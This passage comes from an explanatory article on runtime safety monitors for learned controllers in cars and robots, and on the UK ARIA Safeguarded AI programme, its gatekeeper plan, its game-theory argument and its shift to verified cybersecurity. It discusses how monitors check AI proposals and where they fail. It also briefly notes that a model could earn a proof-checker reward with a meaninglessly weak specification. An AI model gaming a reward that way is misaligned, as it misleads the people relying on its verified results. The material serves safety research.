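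All these calculations assume that the new images resemble the measured ones. Suppose the engineers collected their 99 errors in daylight, and that at night the network overestimates the distance by more than the 3-metre margin in 40% of images. The engineers could not detect this from the daylight data. Researchers call such a change in the images distribution shift. Li and colleagues use the absence of distribution shift as their example of an assumption that connects a model to the real world, and state that the confidence from conformal monitoring cannot be trusted once the assumption fails.

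Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night. The night margin might be 9 metres, and the car would then brake at 61 metres. This works for conditions that someone has thought of and that the car can recognise. In an ordinary program, `must_brake` could check its precondition by testing whether the speed lies between 0 and 60,000, but no test of a single image can show that it comes from the same distribution as the calibration images.

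The safeguard can also shift the network's inputs. When a filter alters the network's actions, the machine reaches positions it would not have reached otherwise, and its camera records scenes from new angles. Errors measured without the filter may then be a poor guide to errors in operation, so engineers need to measure them with the filter on.

### Keeping foundation models outside the trusted part

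Foundation models are large networks trained on varied data and adapted to many tasks. They include the vision-language-action models that control many robots. Several proposals from 2026 use foundation models without making the safety argument depend on them.

Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda in which a foundation model helps turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects, positions and relations that other programs can check. The component that produces the description must also report its uncertainty and the conditions in which it is valid, and must return "unknown" when those conditions do not hold. A monitor uses the description to decide whether the learned controller may keep control. They separate capability from authority, so a powerful model can propose actions but cannot carry them out unchecked. They add that a threshold found by testing, such as the level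 of uncertainty at which a backup takes over, is empirical evidence and not a formal guarantee.

Other designs apply the principle to decisions above the level of steering and braking. In *GURU* (2026), learned agents make proposals at several levels of an engineering operation, a rules engine checks them, and validated algorithms take over when a proposal fails. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most safeguards for cars check whether the car will collide or leave the road. The paper's monitor checks whether a high-level command would leave the car able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget.

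Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a related arrangement. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer in the car that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop". Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at Waymo, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). But the checking layer is itself based on AI, so it is not the small, verifiable monitor of the Simplex design. Waymo gives neither a proof about the layer nor a figure for how often it intervenes. The 200 million miles are evidence about the whole system and do not show how much the layer contributes. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes a parallel classical safety stack alongside the AI driving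 system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) leaves the robot's vision-language-action model unchanged and bases its filter on the geometry of the work area. In a fixed workplace, engineers can measure this geometry in advance and avoid some of the uncertainty of perception.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a barrier-function filter on a robot arm that had to detect obstacles. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. They used two vision-language-action models and ran every combination 20 times. Without a filter, the models trained on ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle in every run. With the filter, the arm had no collisions in the 240 runs of the main test, so the collision rate is below about 1 in 80 with 95%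 confidence, for obstacles like those in the test. The filter also prevented every collision with obstacles of unfamiliar size, type and position.

The filter's guarantee is narrower than this result. A neural network finds the obstacle in the camera image, and the filter represents the obstacle and the robot's hand as ellipsoids that must not touch. If the network overlooks the obstacle, the filter cannot avoid it. The condition also covers only the hand, so it would not stop the robot's elbow from hitting something.

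### What safeguards cost

The experiments with the robot arm also show how much performance a safeguard can take away. Huang and colleagues recorded how often the arm completed its task, whether or not it hit the obstacle:

| Model and task | No filter | Filter, same training | Filter, training on varied paths | Filter, training on detours round obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
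| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With the same training, the filter nearly stopped the π0.5 model from completing its tasks. Huang and colleagues explain that the filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations hardly covered, where the model no longer produced useful actions. They then replaced 150 of the 200 demonstrations with more varied ones, and the success rate recovered. The retrained model still needed the filter to avoid obstacles reliably. Without the filter, it avoided familiar obstacles in 65% to 80% of runs and unfamiliar ones in 35% to 50%.

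Safeguards can also do harm by intervening needlessly. If a car's monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly demands braking in 1 check in 10,000, the car brakes for no reason 3.6 times an hour, which annoys passengers and endangers the drivers behind. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces these false alarms but increases the risk that it misses a real danger. The right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues note that a lift door can reopen needlessly quite often, since people can take the stairs, but it must almost never fail to detect a person in the way.

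Bansal and colleagues try to reduce needless braking without losing the safety guarantee. An earlier version of their design braked for every obstacle its lidar detected and the network had missed, even one in the next lane. The new version uses the network's estimate of the lane markings, so it brakes only for obstacles in the car's lane, eases off the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives if the obstacle detector fails, as long as the lane estimate is right and does not depend on the obstacle detector. If the lane estimate fails too, the new design is at least as risky as the old one and can be riskier. The detector and the lane estimate also rely on the same sensors, so heavy rain, for example, could affect both.

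Bansal and colleagues also added a step in which the safety layer sends the driving system the limit its plan would break and requests another plan. The backup takes over only if the second plan also fails the check. The kind of end-to-end network they used in most tests cannot accept such limits, so they tested this step separately with a conventional planner.

The hardest cases have no safe fallback. A compiler can safely stop when its checker rejects an answer, but a machine in motion usually cannot stop without consequences. A car that brakes to a halt on a motorway avoids the obstacle but may be hit from behind, and two backup systems on an aircraft may issue conflicting commands. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. If the monitor deals with the ground first, the aircraft may cross the boundary. Engineers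 can design one backup that considers both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

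## Who funds this work, and what they are trying to show

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds research at the limits of what is technically possible, runs the Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, who designed it, wanted to show that an AI system could run something as important as an electricity grid under a mathematical guarantee. The programme has since changed course, and its newest projects are about software.

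### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple began his 2024 thesis with the weaknesses of two methods companies use to test powerful AI models. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed list of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers. Even if they find none, a user may still get an unsafe answer by wording a question differently or by building the model into a larger program that calls it many times. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke unsafe behaviour, but they can't try everything. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would cover an infinite family of starting conditions, as the braking proof covers every permitted distance.

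His plan was to use AI to produce the guarantee. Researchers would adapt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, to do three jobs:

- help experts write a world model and a safety specification that people can read and audit;
- search for proofs that a controller meets the specification, and pass the certificates to a formally verified checker;
- serve as the starting point for training a controller that is easy to verify.

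Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. As with neural certificates, nobody would have to trust the search, but people would still have to trust the world model, which he wanted teams of humans to audit. A backup controller would take over whenever the checks on the main one failed.

By the end of the programme, he wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. The AI system would have to be both more efficient and more robust than existing operations, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He divided the work into three areas and aimed each at something sceptics say about guaranteed AI:

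| Area | Claim to refute | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Continues, with more money |
| Machine learning | Training AI that provably meets such a specification would not be economically competitive | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems, because ordinary AI would be good enough | Pilots funded, second phase dropped, budget now aimed at cybersecurity |

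Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice, offered £14.2 million, enough for three to six teams, for software to connect world models from different fields. The teams were to design a common language for these models, so that the connected models could represent, for example, how a lockdown changes the demand for electricity or how the development of a vaccine changes the course of an epidemic.

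Dalrymple wanted a single institution to do the machine-learning work under strict security, while the tooling would be open to everyone. He expected success to make accidents rarer but also misuse easier, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a harmful one.

### Fifteen years and five per cent

The programme also had a strategic purpose. Dalrymple argued that rival powers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. They would use those systems to strengthen society's defences against dangerous AI, and lift the restriction once the defences were good enough. He thought such an agreement could hold if scientists were convinced that strengthening the defences would take less than 15 years, and that the restricted AI would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

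These figures come from a simple game with two players. Each chooses between restricted and unrestricted AI. A catastrophic accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race with unrestricted AI that behaves well is worth 1. Players on the restricted route get only a fraction α₀ of the value for T years and the full value afterwards. Later income counts for less, at a rate of 5.33% a year, which was the main US interest rate when Dalrymple wrote. The share of the full value that the restricted route keeps is therefore

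α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533.

Dalrymple hoped the true figures would be ten years and about 17%. With those figures, γ¹⁰ is 0.595, and α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

Now suppose that one player thinks about breaking the agreement. It would almost certainly win the race, but unrestricted AI might end in catastrophe. Dalrymple had no data for that probability and used 50%, the value he considered least confident. Breaking the agreement is then worth about 0.5. If restricted AI is completely safe, keeping the agreement is worth 0.66, so cheating does not pay. The same calculation gives these results for the three cases he considered:

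| Case | Years of restriction | Value meanwhile | Value kept overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What would then be true | 10 | 17% | 66% |

A 15-year restriction that yields 5% in the meantime keeps 49% of the value, so his two thresholds are close to the break-even point. The research programme was meant to move governments from the top row to one of the others.

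The argument depends on the assumed 50% chance of catastrophe. A government that puts the chance at 20% expects a value of 0.8 from breaking the agreement, compared with 0.66 from keeping it. Dalrymple's own sensitivity analysis also shows that at low accident probabilities, each player does better by cheating even though both would prefer the agreement. A lower discount rate favors keeping the agreement. At 1% a year, the ten-year restriction keeps about 92% of the value, and cheating is better only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 8%.

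Even where the agreement is worth keeping, a side that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, so each side needs a way to check on the other. Dalrymple wanted the tooling to be open partly so that countries could verify certificates from each other's AI systems. But a certificate can show only that one system follows the rules, not that a country has no uncertified systems running.

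### Choosing what to guarantee

ARIA launched its applications call early, in August 2024, so that future users could influence the tools. The call offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects lasting 12 to 15 months. Some teams would develop products, and others would be potential customers with problems to solve. The teams were to find out what operators needed, collect data, and write models and specifications by hand. ARIA would then choose two to four teams and spend about £8 million more on proofs of concept and products. It hoped that by 2028 at least one operator would be using such a system in its daily work.

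An application had to meet seven conditions:

- The problem comes in many sizes, from almost trivial to beyond present methods.
- The underlying science is already understood and the relevant quantities can be measured.
- Small differences at the start do not make the outcome unpredictable.
- A lack of trust is what keeps AI out.
- The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
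- Success would be worth billions of pounds.
- An existing method provides a baseline for comparison.

The second and third conditions avoid the worst modelling problems that critics of guaranteed safe AI raise. A power grid meets them fairly well, since engineers know its physics and operators already measure it. Weather prediction was also on ARIA's list of possible applications, but it fits the third condition badly because small measurement errors grow quickly the further ahead one forecasts.

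ARIA deliberately left verified software out of the call, though it also met the conditions, and chose physical systems, which were harder and less popular. It described verified software as well suited to a simplified gatekeeper, in which the specification replaces a separate world model. But the agency's mission is to change what people think is possible or valuable, and it judged that the AI community already thought verified software was both.

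### What the pilots did

Nine teams received funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project, SAGEflex, focuses on the electricity grid. Great Britain expects millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, and shifting when they use power could free as much energy as several large power stations produce. A central computer would struggle to manage them all, so SAGEflex studies multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns by trial and error to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others.

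Grid operators want a guarantee first because cars that are harmless individually can overload a transformer together. Suppose a street's transformer can supply 300 kilowatts, and 50 cars each learn to charge at 7 kilowatts when electricity is cheap. If they all start at once, they need 350 kilowatts. The specification therefore has to limit the total, which no single car controls. Thomas Morstyn, who leads the project, calls the lack of rigorous safeguards the fundamental gap that keeps the industry from adopting such methods. His team set out to develop safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform on which others can design and compare controllers.

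In the second Oxford project, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker planned to describe business processes as probabilistic models and analyse AI-based systems with PRISM, a tool for verifying such models. Business processes have little in common with a braking car, which shows how loosely the programme used the word "physical". In the 2026 thesis, Ammann calls any system cyber-physical if software and decisions in it interact with "physical or operational processes".

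The project with the most fully documented output is also about operations. *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) describes a joint effort by the start-up HASH and Oxford's computer science department on the supply of chemicals and medicines. HASH reports that during 2025 the team held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. The team also built a library of supply-chain processes and mathematical models of them, and identified the uses of guaranteed AI that looked most promising. According to ARIA, HASH is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

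A supply chain has no single forbidden region like the space beyond the obstacle. Ink & Switch, a software research lab, gives the example of a pandemic in which demand for vaccines rises while a factory is short of workers and refrigerated transport is scarce. Planners have to decide which sites make which medicines and which shipments to reroute. A choice that makes sense at one factory can cause a shortage several steps later or stop production of another critical medicine. The interviews were meant to identify which of these outcomes a specification must rule out.

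The University of York received £460,000 to study, in simulation, how frontier models could safely be part of a complete automated driving system. Of the funded projects, this one is closest to the braking car.

ARIA asked the pilots for requirements, test problems and models, and left the verified controllers for the second phase. The pilots can therefore show that people in these industries want guarantees, and what those guarantees would have to cover, but they were not designed to show that anyone can provide them.

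### The change of course

ARIA first stopped the competition in the machine-learning area. The competition was for a single £18 million grant, nearly a third of the programme's budget, which would have gone to a non-profit organisation with strong security. ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and had then invited bids, due by 1 October 2025.

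Dalrymple explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same trend. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the required abilities anyway, so a separate team had much less to add. He would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop, he agreed.

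The £18 million went to tooling meant to cover not only the control of physical systems but also software, computer chips and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send commands over dedicated wires and now often use the internet, which exposes them to attack. He also pointed out that software gives results faster than physical engineering, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly.

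He also made the tools public because AI companies need difficult tasks for training their models, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, since the proof must cover every case. But a model could still earn the reward with a specification too weak to mean much, like the one that accepted an empty list.

ARIA changed the applications area next. It explained that it had originally hoped companies might not release the most dangerous AI for general use, and that a gatekeeper would offer a much safer way to use it than an open chat service. Powerful models were released to the public anyway, and ARIA concluded that its hypothesis had proved false. It decided not to hold the second call for physical applications. The pilots could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few teams with exceptional results.

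Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, she gives a second, strategic reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, whether or not governments agree to restrict AI. This abandons, at least for now, the game described above, and with it the main reason why the programme had to prove its point on physical systems.

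### Proofs against hackers

The new applications call opened on 20 May 2026 with £20 million for cybersecurity. ARIA argued that attackers have the advantage today because defenders must protect every entry point, while an attacker needs only one. In principle, a proof that covers every possible input to a program would leave no flaw to exploit, because someone attacking over a network can only send it bits. A proof about a car can't cover every case in this way, because there is no complete list of what can happen on a road.

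ARIA limits the claim to what it calls pure cyber, which excludes attacks that rely on tricking employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. By that estimate, perfect proofs would leave 60–70% of the cost untouched, much as a perfect proof of the Mars lander's code would have left most of the lander's risk in place.

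The call asked for three to six "blue teams" to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, at roughly £2.5–3.5 million each. A separate "red team" would attack the results. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and the blue team spends the last week studying the attack and choosing a harder target. Projects that run from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 have time for about eight cycles.

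ARIA expects some specifications to be incomplete and some assumptions to fail. A proof would not catch these problems, so a red team looks for them. The team sees the whole development process, just as the hackers who attacked the verified helicopter and quadcopter in DARPA's HACMS programme saw the source code. Kathleen Fisher, who ran HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

ARIA has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million, more than the call originally offered. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Further blue teams can apply at any time. For the latest round, Innovate UK Business Connect gave a deadline of 31 October 2026 and a decision date of 30 November. In early December the call was still open, but ARIA had not yet set dates for the next round. It expects to fund only a few more projects this way and may make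 no awards in some rounds.

### What is left for physical systems

The programme still includes mathematical work on physical guarantees. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as active, including Alessandro Abate's on certifying AI agents in the world, Radu Calinescu's on models that involve chance, and Mirco Giacobbe's on supermartingale certificates. ARIA has closed others, including Vanessa Kosoy's on the learning theory of AI safety.

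Ammann doubts that anyone will find a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and she prefers neural certificates. The toolkit is meant to store each certificate with the world model it applies to and any counterexamples, so that AI agents can learn from failed attempts. It would also accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, and let many agents work on separate copies at once. These features would help equally with proofs about brakes and encryption.

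She names energy, transport, medical devices and industrial processes as later applications. Some would be planning tools whose recommendations carry a guarantee relative to a model, and others would be complete control systems with a monitor and a backup controller. Both depend on the underlying tools maturing first. She leaves open whether there will be another applications call in 2027. The programme ends that December, so teams funded by such a call would have less than a year, whereas the 2024 pilots had 12 to 15 months just to prepare.

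The cybersecurity projects can protect physical systems indirectly. A verified firewall could stop an attacker from sending false commands to a power station, but it would not block a genuine command from a controller that had wrongly estimated the load on a line.

### Criticisms of the programme

The clearest objection comes from ARIA's own documents, which excluded verified software in 2024 because people already believed in it, then put it first in 2026. Ammann answers that HACMS showed what was possible in principle, but the effort needed for proofs grew too fast with the size of the system. ARIA is now betting that verification can scale if AI does most of the work. The distinction is reasonable, given how much effort the proof of seL4 took.

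Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning grant because AI companies would develop the same abilities without it. Those companies now also verify software, as in Google DeepMind's work on Signal and Anthropic's on open-source libraries. ARIA's money adds most where companies have little reason to work, for example on open tools, independent red teams and unglamorous infrastructure. By the same reasoning, physical systems should have received more of it, because no company has published a comparable proof for a robot or a taxi.

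Two of the three sceptical claims also remain unanswered. The machine-learning area was cancelled, so the programme no longer has a team assigned to show that a provably safe controller can compete with an ordinary one. Without the second phase of applications, it also has no funded way to get an operator to use one. Ammann hopes that others will build the most important applications after the programme ends.

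Other critics object to ARIA as a whole. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA has given more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture capital projects, in some cases days after the recipient set up a British subsidiary. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said it was unclear how this benefits the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK and that its contracts bring the benefits of foreign work back to the country. The cybersecurity call normally requires more than half of each project's cost and staff time to be in the UK.

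### Programmes in the United States

American agencies began earlier and mostly funded work on systems with learned components. DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in 2017 to study cyber-physical systems that contain machine learning. The program combined analysis during design with monitoring in operation, so that the evidence for safety stays up to date as the system and its surroundings change. One of its test problems, from Boeing, was a neural network that estimates from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. This problem has the same difficulty as the braking benchmark, which also relies on a camera.

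In 2022 DARPA started Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic in the hope that the resulting systems will be easier to analyse than networks alone. In 2024 it announced AI Quantified, a broader programme that is not limited to physical systems. Its aim is to find mathematics that can predict when an AI system will succeed or fail, so that users have more to rely on than past test scores.

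The US National Science Foundation set up Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with $20 million, partly from the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It awarded about $11 million in a first round of grants that autumn. The foundation argued, much as Dalrymple does in criticizing evaluations, that a fixed test set gives limited assurance about a system that will meet untested conditions. The program supported university research in general, with no plan like ARIA's to move from theory to a working product.

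### Rules for learned components

A guarantee has commercial value only if the people who approve aircraft and cars accept it. In aviation, they already accept formal proofs about ordinary software. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, requires developers to trace their code to written requirements, and its supplement DO-333 lets them replace some tests with proofs. A neural network does not fit this scheme because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

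The European Union Aviation Safety Agency looks at how developers made the neural network. Under its March 2024 guidance, it checks whether the training data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and how well the network performs on data not used in training. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act on their own. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year separates networks that stay fixed after training from networks that keep learning in service. A proof about a fixed network stays valid, whereas a network that keeps learning would need a new proof after every change, or a monitor that does not depend on the network.

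Car makers have had a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a method, developed with the self-driving company Wayve, for testing whether data sets cover the conditions in which a car is designed to drive. A Warwick professor presented the method to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles in October 2025. Such a test could show that the 99 daylight images used to calibrate the braking car's camera include no night scenes, but it would not limit what the car does at night.

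Regulators who wanted mathematical guarantees would also have to check whether a machine matches the one in the proof, a problem that Dickson raised and Ammann lists among the programme's open challenges. They can compare an installed software file with the verified one bit by bit, but for a car they would have to check that the brakes, tyres and cameras still match the model after years of wear.
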